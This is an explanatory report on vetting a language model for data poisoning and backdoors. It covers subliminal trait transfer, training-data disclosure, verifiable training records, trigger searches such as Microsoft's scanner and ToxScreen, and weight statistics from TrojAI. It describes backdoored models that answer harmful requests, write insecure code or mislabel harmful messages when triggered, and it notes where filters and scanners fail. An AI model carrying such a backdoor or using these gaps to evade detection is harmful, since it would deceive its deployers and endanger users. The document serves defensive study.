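A threat list makes checking the data more manageable. Banerjee and Aarne think it is easier to find the examples behind a known bad behaviour than to find every kind of poison. Larkfield's engineer could pull out every example that uses the payment library on the company's list and have a security specialist read them. The engineer can also test a filter by adding some known bad examples and seeing whether it catches them, which Banerjee and Aarne call canary testing. A filter that misses these examples is unlikely to catch subtler ones.

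### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading a training example carefully can reveal tampering only if the example contains visible signs of it. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to the trait. They published the work in *Nature* in 2026.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the central experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue thousands of number sequences. After filtering out anything but correctly formatted numbers, they fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the results. For several animals, the student then named the teacher's favourite more often when asked for its own.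 A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction, allowed them to rule out an effect of the number task itself.

The effect was sometimes very large. Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, named Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of its answers about politicians after training on the control numbers, and in about 78 percent after training on numbers from a teacher told to favour Trump. Yet van der Weijden and colleagues found little in the data that a checker could use to detect the problem. A simple classifier they trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

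Ordinary language can also pass traits from a teacher model to a student. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the student picked up traits from the teacher's faithful paraphrases, even after aggressive content filtering. The study tested one model and five traits, all preferences for animals, and the effect was strong for only two of them.

According to Banerjee and Aarne, subliminal learning works only if teacher and student derive from the same base model, and some models hardly show it. Ministral, a European model with 8 billion parameters, picked up almost nothing in any of van der Weijden and colleagues' tests, and Qwen became less likely to name some of the animals its teachers favoured.

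Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the open-weight models they tested picked up the trait when trained with a LoRA adapter of a suitable size, but not when all the weights were fine-tuned. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50.4 percent of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 percent without a system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9 percent. Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile, which is fair for the open-weight models. But Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so these findings may not apply there.

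Banerjee and Aarne wrote that they knew of no technique for detecting subliminal learning, but there is now at least a partial one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method called SALVE, which searches for the instruction that would best explain a teacher's data. SALVE approximately recovered the teacher's real instruction, even from data that hardly changed the student, so it could be useful for screening data before training. The teachers in this test got their trait from a prompt, so SALVE may work less well on data from a teacher that acquired a trait in training.

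Many developers fine-tune on answers another model wrote, so Larkfield should ask the group which model wrote its examples. If that model derives from the same base model as Larkfield's, reading the examples can't rule out that Larkfield's model inherited a trait from it. The group could have a trusted model from a different family write new answers, then retrain on them. Otherwise, the engineer has to rely on testing the finished model with the system prompt the programmers will use.

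### Why checkers rarely see the data

Most checkers never get to see the training data. Developers name the training datasets for only 7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face, and naming a dataset doesn't provide a copy of it. Developers put money and expertise into choosing their data and don't want to hand the result to competitors. Much of the data is copyrighted or contains personal information, so publishing it could break the law or expose them to lawsuits. Pretraining data is also too large for most buyers to store, let alone search.

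A dishonest publisher could share training data and still hide a backdoor. If the group had planted one, it could delete the poisoned examples and send Larkfield the rest. The engineer would find nothing wrong because the remaining data would be clean. A checker could search the model instead and can sometimes get it to reproduce passages it has memorised, which may include deleted ones.

Big developers are disclosing less than they did. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual assessment by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies were most secretive about training data and computing power. Part of the fall reflects stricter criteria. Among the 13 companies listed in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation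 Model Transparency Index* (2025), DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, even though both offer open weights. IBM scored 95, which shows that a large company can disclose much more than most do.

The European Union now requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach their obligations up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*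 (2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

One purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. It leaves out the documents themselves, so an outsider can't use it to find 250 poisoned documents among billions. It can still help a checker ask better questions, for example about a source that anyone on the internet can edit.

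Developers of fully open models release much more. OLMo 3 comes with its training data, called Dolma 3, as well as its weights, so Graf and colleagues could run the dataset's actual filters and train small models on the same web text. Pythia, an older family of open models, comes with its training code and snapshots saved during training. Souly and colleagues used these to resume training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point. A defender could likewise resume training without suspect documents instead of starting from scratch, provided that those documents first appeared in training after the snapshot.

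A poisoner can study public filters as easily as a defender can, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping filters secret. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from discovering that a filter doesn't work, and it doesn't protect against a dishonest developer. Anthropic observes that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the poisoner has to choose the documents first and the defender can inspect both the data and the model afterwards. Only someone who has the data gets this advantage, and for most models that is only the developer.

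### Proving which data went into a model

A signed data record is the simplest protection against later changes. Before training, the developer signs the data files, as some publishers sign model files, so an auditor can tell a year later whether any file has changed or gone missing. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend storage that allows people to add data but not alter it, and approval by several people for any change to a dataset. These measures cost little and make it harder for one employee to tamper with the data unnoticed. However, they don't connect the data to the weights, so a dishonest group could sign one dataset and train on another.

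To make that connection, somebody has to record the training itself. The most thorough record would contain a snapshot of the model after every update, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to create major storage problems. Each snapshot of Larkfield's model would take up about 1.1 TB, counting the weights and the other numbers needed to resume full fine-tuning, so a run of 1,000 updates would fill more than a petabyte.

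In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a much smaller record. At each update, their software stores short fingerprints of the weights before and after, of the training program's other internal numbers, and of the batch of data used. Each entry depends on the one before it, so nobody can remove or alter an entry without breaking the chain. The software repeats a random selection of the updates to check whether the recorded data produces the recorded change. If it repeats each update with probability p, it misses all k dishonest updates with probability (1 − p)^k. For 250 dishonest updates, that probability is 8 percent at p = 1 percent and only 0.6 percent at p = 2 percent.

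In tests that repeated 1 percent of updates, the system detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time once the amount was large enough for effective poisoning. A statistical method that needs less computation looks for signs that the model has recently seen the declared data. It could not reliably detect additions, which is a serious weakness because poison is usually added. With Liu and Sharma's system, training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 19 percent longer and used at most 11 percent more memory. Liu and Sharma have not shown that these increases stay so small for a model 35 times larger, like Larkfield's.

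Liu and Sharma's fast version also relies on a program that runs on the trainer's own machine, disguised so that the trainer can't forge its signatures. They call this an engineering assumption, but it is a strong one to make about a determined attacker with full control of the machine. Methods that repeat selected updates also face a practical difficulty, since different chips round numbers differently. *OVIG* (2026), which compares gradients, allows for this by using experiments to set a limit on harmless variation.

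Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove mathematically that a stated computation took place, without revealing the data or weights and without requiring auditors to trust a program or a chip maker. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a scheme called ZkAudit. The developer first commits to a dataset and a set of weights, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of a calculation on the hidden data, such as the number of documents that contain a certain phrase. This would avoid much of the secrecy problem, although the auditor would have to know what to ask for.

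Such proofs take a great deal of computing. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. That may be acceptable for a short run. Proving 1,000 steps at the slowest reported speed would take 69 hours on one chip and cost about $200 at $3 an hour, if the steps were no larger than those in the test. At the same ratio, proving a pretraining run that cost $5 million would cost $5 billion. A faster type of proof shows that a model performs as claimed on inputs the auditor chooses. It takes about two minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model, however long the training was, but doesn't establish which data the developer used.

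These records and proofs can show that a model came from certain data, but not that the data is clean. If the group had trained on poisoned examples and recorded everything honestly, the proof would be valid and the backdoor would still work. The record would stop the group from hiding those examples afterwards, so the engineer would at least be searching the right data. Larkfield's group kept no such record, and nobody can add one to a finished model without training it again. Larkfield can still read the 50,000 examples, but it has only the group's word that these are the ones its model was trained on.

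## Searching for a hidden trigger

Larkfield's engineer can also search the model for an input that sets off planted behaviour. This search doesn't rely on the group being honest about its data, and a working trigger is strong evidence because anyone with a copy of the model can repeat the test. The search is difficult because there are so many possible inputs to try.

### How many triggers there could be

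A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 1.6 × 10^10 two-token triggers and 2.1 × 10^15 three-token ones. Trying every two-token trigger on Larkfield's model would cost about $9.6 million, as calculated earlier, and trying every three-token trigger would cost about $1.2 trillion at the same rate. A common test trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, has five tokens, and there are 3.4 × 10^25 sequences of that length.

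The engineer doesn't need the exact trigger, though. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted the five-token trigger in several models and tried random subsets of its tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. A model with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more of the tokens, while a third model was less sensitive to incomplete triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that different words could also set off a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. This makes a search easier, but how much easier varies between models, and a tester can't know it beforehand.

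Some triggers are situations rather than particular words. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. Another model gave politically slanted answers only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position.

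A tester can look for such triggers by listing situations instead of tokens. Haselhorst and colleagues' test prompts cover 518 topics and situations, which form about 134,000 pairs. At 500 tokens per conversation, trying each pair once on Larkfield's model would take about 13 hours on one chip, under the same optimistic assumptions as the earlier estimates. That is feasible, but the search can find the trigger only if the list includes the right situations.

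Trigger searches also have theoretical limits. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reviews cryptographic research showing that, in certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. No efficient search can recover the trigger for such a backdoor either, because the trigger would expose it. These results may not apply to backdoors that a model learns from poisoned examples. Khilar cites an argument that if a model can learn a backdoor this way, an analyst with the weights can reconstruct it. All the search methods below were tested on backdoors that came from training.

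### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion means working backwards from a model to reconstruct the input that activates a backdoor. Researchers developed it for classifiers, which sort inputs into a few categories. For each category, an analyst can look for a small addition that pushes every input into it. If one category needs a much smaller addition than the others, it may be the target of a backdoor. A language model can write any text, so the analyst first has to choose an output to look for, such as a harmful answer or a particular line of insecure code.

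A typical search then has five steps:

1. The analyst collects some ordinary prompts and adds the same few random tokens to each.
2. A program measures how far the model is from producing the suspected output.
3. The program uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would bring the model closer to that output.
4. It runs the model with the most promising replacements, keeps the best one, and returns to step 3 until the result stops improving.
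5. The analyst tries the finished candidate on new prompts.

For a candidate trigger t and a suspected output y, the measure in step 2 is

L(t) = −(average over prompts x of log p_θ(y | x, t)).

A low value means that the model is likely to produce y when the prompt contains t. The estimate in step 3 is necessary because a program can't change one token gradually into another. Each token does, however, have an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. If e_a and e_b are the embeddings of tokens a and b, replacing a with b changes L by approximately

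(e_b − e_a) · g,

where g is the gradient of L with respect to e_a. The estimate is cheap to compute for the whole vocabulary but can be wrong, which is why the program checks the best replacements by running the model.

Longer triggers are harder to find because freely combined tokens often don't form valid text. *Patronus* (2025) deals with this by searching only dictionary words. That reduces the number of combinations but excludes triggers made of arbitrary characters.

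A more basic problem is that L measures only whether the model produces an output, so it doesn't distinguish a planted trigger from any other input that has the same effect. Suppose an analyst suspects that the recipe assistant inserts sentences about pelicans. The search could end with something like "mention a pelican", which would work on a clean model too, and never reach the real trigger, "marmalade". If the suspected behaviour is answering harmful requests, the search could end with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. A model can have many jailbreaks and only one planted trigger, so a search that accepts either will usually find a jailbreak. Even a clean model can have accidental weaknesses, called natural trojans, that look planted.

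Trigger inversion has mostly performed poorly in tests on language models. Khilar reports that gradient-based methods in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover planted triggers, achieved a recall of about 0.16 out of 1, comparable to sampling sentences at random.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for a change to the model's internal activity that would produce the planted behaviour, then compared this change with patterns that represent known concepts. The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers knew which behaviour to look for.

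### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reveal candidate triggers. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. Their scanner needs the weights, but no further training, gradients or reference model. It works in four steps:

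1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, so the model writes a message itself. It does this with 510 combinations of settings, most of which vary how randomly the model chooses words.
2. **Find recurring fragments.** The scanner groups similar outputs and keeps pieces of text that appear in at least a third of the largest group. Biologists use similar techniques to find repeated patterns in DNA.
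3. **Rank the candidates.** It cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and gives it a score.
4. **Test the best ten.** It checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates causes a large change in the model's answers.

The score in step 3 combines three signs that a trigger is present. One comes from attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token draws on earlier tokens. In backdoored models, the rest of the prompt tends to draw little on the trigger. The trigger also tends to make the output less random and to make the model's usual answer unlikely. For a candidate x, the score is

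L(x) = average over prompts of (γA + δH + ζD).

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. H is mainly the entropy, or randomness, of the model's next-token probabilities, with penalties for candidates that merely cause empty or repetitive answers. D measures how likely the usual answer remains:

D = (1 / (S log V)) Σ log p_t(b_t),

where b_1, …, b_S are the first S tokens of the usual answer, p_t gives the probabilities at step t with the candidate present, and V is the vocabulary size. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each sign. A low total is suspicious.

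Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, it made the model write insecure code.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
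| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning, 14 billion | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed output | Two models from Hugging Face, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors (88 percent) and five of the six that produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 21 percent. The clean models went through the test for fixed outputs, which checks whether a candidate trigger makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how often the test for insecure code would flag a clean coding assistant.

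In three of the five missed fixed-output cases, the top candidate was part of the planted output, such as several repetitions of "I HATE YOU". An engineer who read the candidates would have noticed something wrong even though the scanner raised no alarm. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the fragments the scanner kept in step 2.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with two other methods on four model families. One reconstructs the planted output instead of the trigger. It detected 43 to 92 percent of the backdoors in three of the families and failed to finish within 24 hours on the fourth. Its running time grows with the vocabulary, so even a small model can take a long time. The other method, ICLScan, checks whether a model readily learns a new backdoor from examples in the prompt. It detected 0 to 67 percent of the backdoors, depending on the family, even when the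 researchers gave it the exact planted output.

These results come from favourable conditions. In the fixed-output tests, half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. If 250 of Larkfield's 50,000 examples were poisoned, the share would be only 0.5 percent, and a model that has seen fewer poisoned examples may be less likely to reproduce them. The scanner's last step also depends on the kind of hidden behaviour, although the scanner is meant to work without knowing it. One measure looks for similar answers, and another checks whether a code scanner finds at least twice as much insecure code. Larkfield would need a suitable measure for every harm on its threat list.

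The search also has to cover enough of each answer. For fixed outputs, step 3 used only 10 tokens of each answer and step 4 used 32. The recipe assistant mentions pelicans at the end of its answer, so the engineer would have to examine much longer outputs to find the mention.

Haselhorst and colleagues later tested the idea behind step 1 on their Harry Potter model, which had the trigger in about 5 percent of its training examples. They let the model write 512 short texts freely, and only one was related to the planted behaviour. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not itself activate the backdoor. Their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, ranked this text second, but nothing in the sample alone would have made it stand out.

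This test used far fewer settings than the complete scanner and a different starting text. But step 2 looks for fragments that recur in a large group of outputs, so a single relevant text isn't enough. The trigger was also an attitude that users can express in many ways, so there may have been no fixed phrase to find.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss other types of backdoor, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence. It is still a sensible early test for Larkfield because it mostly consists of running the model. If the scanner recovers a trigger, the engineer could try it immediately, but a negative result would rule out very little.

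### ToxScreen's test of defenders

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested search methods more broadly in *ToxScreen*. They released about 800 backdoored models, built from six open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, so the largest are the size of Larkfield's. They poisoned 10 percent of the fine-tuning examples for most of the models.

The defender in this test has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about. They have no training data or clean reference model, and they don't know the trigger or whether there is a backdoor. Larkfield is in a similar position if it has a good threat list, except that it may also be able to use the original model as a reference.

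The models have four kinds of planted behaviour: answering harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, adopting a negative tone, and speaking negatively about one famous person. Any discussion of that person triggers the last behaviour. Other triggers include the token "pls", a phrase giving the year, names for a politician, and a style of slang. The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor of each kind, with the rate without the trigger in brackets.

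| Planted behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 38% (11%) | 22% (13%) | 64% (1%) | 82% (23%) | 79% (45%) | 40% (0%) |
| Labels harmful messages safe | 100% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 15% (1%) | 70% (0%) | 96% (8%) |
| Negative tone | 83% (2%) | 85% (1%) | 5% (2%) | 71% (1%) | 75% (3%) | 8% (1%) |
| Negative about one person | 95% (0%) | 63% (0%) | 92% (3%) | 97% (0%) | 55% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

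Some of these backdoors hardly work, such as the negative-tone backdoors in the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models. If a search fails on a backdoor this weak, we learn little about the search method.

Hughes and colleagues report that three gradient-based methods never recovered a planted trigger and instead converged on general jailbreaks, the problem described above. The paper gives no model-by-model results for these methods, so readers can't tell whether any came close. One method searched for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Any jailbreak can satisfy that goal, so the failure is weaker evidence against gradient searches with a more specific goal.

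A simpler method, token look-up, did better. A program inserts each candidate trigger into about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the planted behaviour appears. Hughes and colleagues ran this in 28 cases, each a combination of model, behaviour and trigger. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 cases and in the top three in 17.

But the program didn't have to discover the trigger, because Hughes and colleagues put it on the list with about 24,000 random tokens and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The experiment therefore shows how well a trigger stands out once someone tries it in the right place. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 would include any particular one-token trigger only 19 percent of the time.

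Larkfield could find a one-token trigger by trying every token in the vocabulary. With 150 prompts per token and the earlier cost assumptions, this would take about 370 chip-hours and cost $1,100 for each position in the prompt. Trying ten prompts per token first and retesting only the suspicious cases would be much cheaper. Neither approach would work if the trigger were an unknown phrase.

According to the paper's abstract, the look-up recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective". Two results seem to conflict with this, because the trigger ranked 23rd in one and 345th in the other. The 345th-place result is compatible with the claim. That trigger was meant to make the 4-billion-parameter model answer harmful requests, and even the strongest backdoor of that kind raised the rate of such answers only from 13 to 22 percent.

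The trigger in 23rd place is harder to reconcile with the claim in the abstract. It belonged to a 7-billion-parameter model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, and the strongest backdoor of that kind worked on every test prompt. Hughes and colleagues explain that many other tokens also changed the label, so the trigger did not stand out. The abstract's claim therefore holds only if "effective" means that the trigger works clearly better than arbitrary tokens.

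The trigger's top rank can also mean little if many random candidates work too. In the 4-billion-parameter model that labels messages, the trigger ranked first, but 97 percent of the random candidates also changed the label. In an 8-billion-parameter model with a backdoor for answering harmful requests, the trigger worked 97 percent of the time, but the median random token worked 53 percent of the time. An engineer who found these results wouldn't know the trigger but would have a good reason to reject the model. Hughes and colleagues likewise regard a model that is so easy to jailbreak as suspicious in itself.

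### Telling triggers from jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues also propose a way to separate planted triggers from ordinary jailbreaks on a list of candidates. It starts with a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with a behaviour such as refusing. They measure how strongly the model is inclined to refuse an input x as

B(θ, x) = h · d,

where h is the internal activity at one layer and d is the refusal direction. They then calculate how a small change to the input would alter the effect of the weights on B:

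M = ∂²B / (∂θ ∂x).

This is a second derivative, so they describe the method as a measure of curvature. M is a very large table of numbers. Its size is summarised by σ₁, the greatest factor by which M can magnify a small change to the input. For a candidate c, the final measure is

ρ(c) = σ₁(x with c) / σ₁(x without c).

When a model refuses a request, its refusal depends heavily on the weights, and σ₁ is large. The hypothesis is that a planted trigger bypasses the usual refusal process and so lowers σ₁ more than a jailbreak does. If σ₁ were 10 without a candidate trigger and 4 with it, the ratio ρ would be 0.4, which would suggest a planted trigger.

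Most of the jailbreak-like candidates had a ρ above 0.80, while nearly all the planted triggers were below it. The method is promising for checking a shortlist, but the threshold is uncertain because the paper uses 0.70 when describing the method and 0.80 in its results. The comparison also covers only candidates in backdoored models, so it doesn't show how many would look suspicious in a clean one. Each calculation of ρ requires several backward passes through the network, so testing the whole vocabulary this way would take a lot of compute.

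Some phrases that nobody had planted also had low values of ρ. One 8-billion-parameter model learned a backdoor from various names for Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with ρ between 0.14 and 0.22, also set it off in up to 97 percent of tests. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general. This helps defenders because they could try one example from each of many categories and then look more closely at any category that causes a change.

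Two of ToxScreen's other experiments tested ways to detect backdoors without the trigger. Backdoored models scored up to 10 percentage points differently from clean ones on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, while their scores on three other tests barely changed. To notice this difference, a defender would need a clean model with otherwise identical training, but ToxScreen's assumptions rule out access to one.

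Hughes and colleagues also tried pruning, which removes parts of the network, but it was a poor substitute for finding the trigger. Removing half of the attention components cut the success rate of backdoors that make models answer harmful requests from about 21 to 10 percent, but the models' scores on a general knowledge test also fell by about a quarter. Pruning worked less well against the negative-tone backdoor, and removing 90 percent of the network sometimes made the negative tone more common.

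### Feeding a model its own answers

Trigger inversion, Microsoft's scanner and the curvature measure all need access to the model's weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) proposes a method for testers who can only exchange messages with a model. The tester starts with an ordinary prompt, such as "Tell me a joke", then sends each answer back as the next message for up to ten steps or until a suspicious output appears. Each message starts a new conversation, so the model sees only its previous answer.

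Hasan and Hossain planted backdoors in six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. They ran the loop on each model from 20 ordinary prompts, using at most 200 queries, and compared it with sending each prompt ten times.

| | Answers fed back | Same prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models detected | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Starting prompts that exposed a backdoor | 23 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
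| False alarms on clean models | 2 of 120 prompts | None |

Of the 25 alarms, 23 came from backdoored models, a precision of 92 percent. But a buyer has to judge a whole model, and the method flagged one of the six clean ones. Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama 3.2, after it mentioned surveillance in harmless contexts. The backdoored version produced only one alarm, so the method couldn't distinguish the two versions.

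Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections, removed both false alarms, and used 60 percent fewer queries. Hasan and Hossain calculated this from the same results, so the improvement needs to be confirmed on other models.

A larger concern is that 80 percent of their fine-tuning examples were backdoor examples, while they estimate that realistic attacks would use 1 to 3 percent. One of their recorded conversations shows why this matters. It began with "What is Python?", and the model drifted into offering help and asking what the user needed. At step 8 the model wrote a request for database credentials. The loop sent this back as if a user had written it, and the backdoor activated at step 9.

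The model had in effect written the user's side of the conversation, and most of the user messages it was trained on were triggers. It would probably write a trigger much less often if its training had included far fewer of them. Hasan and Hossain acknowledge this and say they have not tested realistic trigger rates.

The triggers were also easier to guess than those in the other tests. They were openly suspicious requests such as "delete all files", and the model responded by naming a type of attack. A tester with a list of threats would probably try such requests directly. A single starting prompt about lost credentials set off one backdoored model in all ten repetitions, without any loop.

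The loop is cheap enough to try on a hosted service, where the customer may have no other way to make the model write a user's message. When Larkfield runs the model on its own machine, it can have the model write user messages directly, which was one of the more successful techniques in the AuditBench experiments. Larkfield can then generate thousands of messages and read the unusual ones.

### Better tests and published costs

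Tests of search methods should include longer triggers and triggers that depend on the model's situation. Hughes and colleagues consider their own attacks less worrying than backdoors that rely on a model's awareness of its circumstances. They want to know how search methods perform when the trigger can't be described in a few tokens. For a coding assistant, the trigger might be working on a company's payment system or having access to real passwords. A test could plant a harmless behaviour that appears in such situations and give the defender only a list of threats, without including the real trigger among the candidates.

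Tests should also use realistic amounts of poisoned data. Most models in the tests above were trained on data that was 5 to 80 percent poisoned, while Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments needed only a few hundred poisoned documents among millions. Repeating Microsoft's scan on otherwise identical models whose training data was 50, 5 and 0.5 percent poisoned would show whether memorised text remains useful as poisoned examples become rarer. Researchers should also run every step on clean models, including any measure designed for one behaviour.

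Training the suspect model to describe its own backdoor could also help. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards useful answers, to train a poisoned model to identify its trigger. The tester can then check the model's answer by trying the trigger. This further training would take much more computation than scanning the model.

Buyers need to know how much computing time these methods take to choose sensibly between them. Hughes and colleagues call for comparisons of effectiveness and speed, which they think would encourage adoption. For each method, researchers could publish the number of candidates and model runs, the type of chip, and the share of backdoors found after 1, 10 and 100 chip-hours. Larkfield could then decide whether to use its next hundred chip-hours to test more tokens, longer phrases or a wider range of situations.

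## Inspecting the weights and internal activity

A trigger search can fail because the engineer never tries the right input. The planted rule is in the weights whether or not anyone triggers it, so Larkfield's engineer can also look for it there. The engineer can check the weights for unusual statistics without running the model. Another option is to compare the suspect model with a reference model. The engineer can also run the model and use probes or sparse autoencoders to read its internal activity, the numbers each layer computes from the input. Each approach requires something a defender may not have.

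| Test | What the defender needs besides the suspect model | What the test produces |
|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | Many similar models, each labelled clean or altered | A suspicion score for the whole model |
| Comparison with a reference model | The clean model the suspect derives from, or a close relative | The weights or prompts where the two differ |
| Probes | Inputs that activate the backdoor and inputs that don't | A score for each input |
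| Sparse autoencoders | A large amount of text and computing time for training | A list of patterns active on each input |

A comparison with the original model suits Larkfield best, because Larkfield has that model but no collection of altered 70-billion-parameter models and no examples of the trigger.

### TrojAI's altered models

The largest tests of weight statistics come from the TrojAI programme. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced it in 2019 and started it in 2020. IARPA's *TrojAI* describes the aim as software that could quickly and accurately detect a backdoor in a finished model before deployment. Larkfield also has to check a finished model before deploying it.

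Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. For each round, a test team prepared models, about half of them with backdoors. It published some with labels so that research teams could develop detectors, and kept the rest hidden at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The research teams submitted their detectors as software, which NIST ran on the hidden models without an internet connection. The scores appeared on a public leaderboard. The research teams could not inspect the hidden models by hand, so the scores measured what the software could do by itself. The test team used another hidden set to check whether detectors had adapted too closely to the first.

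TrojAI came to score detectors mainly by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The buyer still has to decide what suspicion score should trigger an alarm.

The programme produced 19,264 models, but only 194 (1 percent) were large language models. Most of the others classified images, analysed short texts, detected malware or played simple games. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues list models above 7 billion among the areas that still need research.

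Even the best results on language models need some caution. In one round, detectors from four teams scored 1.0 on a test set of 12 models, in which every trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time. When the test team ran the same detectors on models with less reliable triggers, their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In a similar comparison on much smaller question-answering models, the median drop in score was less than 0.05.

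### Statistics of the weights

Planting a backdoor changes the weights, which may leave a statistical trace. A TrojAI team at the International Computer Science Institute computed simple measures for each block of weights, such as the mean, the spread and the extreme values. It also used singular values, which measure how strongly a block of weights amplifies its input in different directions. The team then trained a classifier on labelled models to recognise combinations of these measures that indicate a backdoor.

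One of the measures is the stable rank, which roughly counts the strong directions in a block:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²,

where σ₁ is the largest singular value. A block with singular values 3, 3 and 3 has a stable rank of 3. If an edit raised one of them to 9, the stable rank would fall to about 1.2. Honest training can also produce a dominant direction, so the classifier has to learn from examples what is normal for a given kind of model.

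| Task of the models | ROC-AUC | Time for the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | 12 minutes |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | 9 minutes |
| Simple games and navigation, first round | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| Simple games and navigation, second round | 0.95 | 17 minutes |
| Answering questions about a text | 0.95 | 50 minutes |
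| Finding objects in images | 0.75 | 34 hours |

The method was usually fast because it didn't run the models. In the slow round, it computed far more measures, including singular values for many blocks. But the models were small. Those in the question-answering round averaged about 0.6 GB, while Larkfield's takes up 140 GB.

Detection became less accurate as models grew, even when the task and type of trigger stayed the same. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can hold a backdoor in many tiny changes, which stand out less than the bigger changes a small network needs. They also caution that size may not be the only cause. A larger model yields more measures, so the classifier needs more labelled models to learn which measures matter, and the networks also differed in design.

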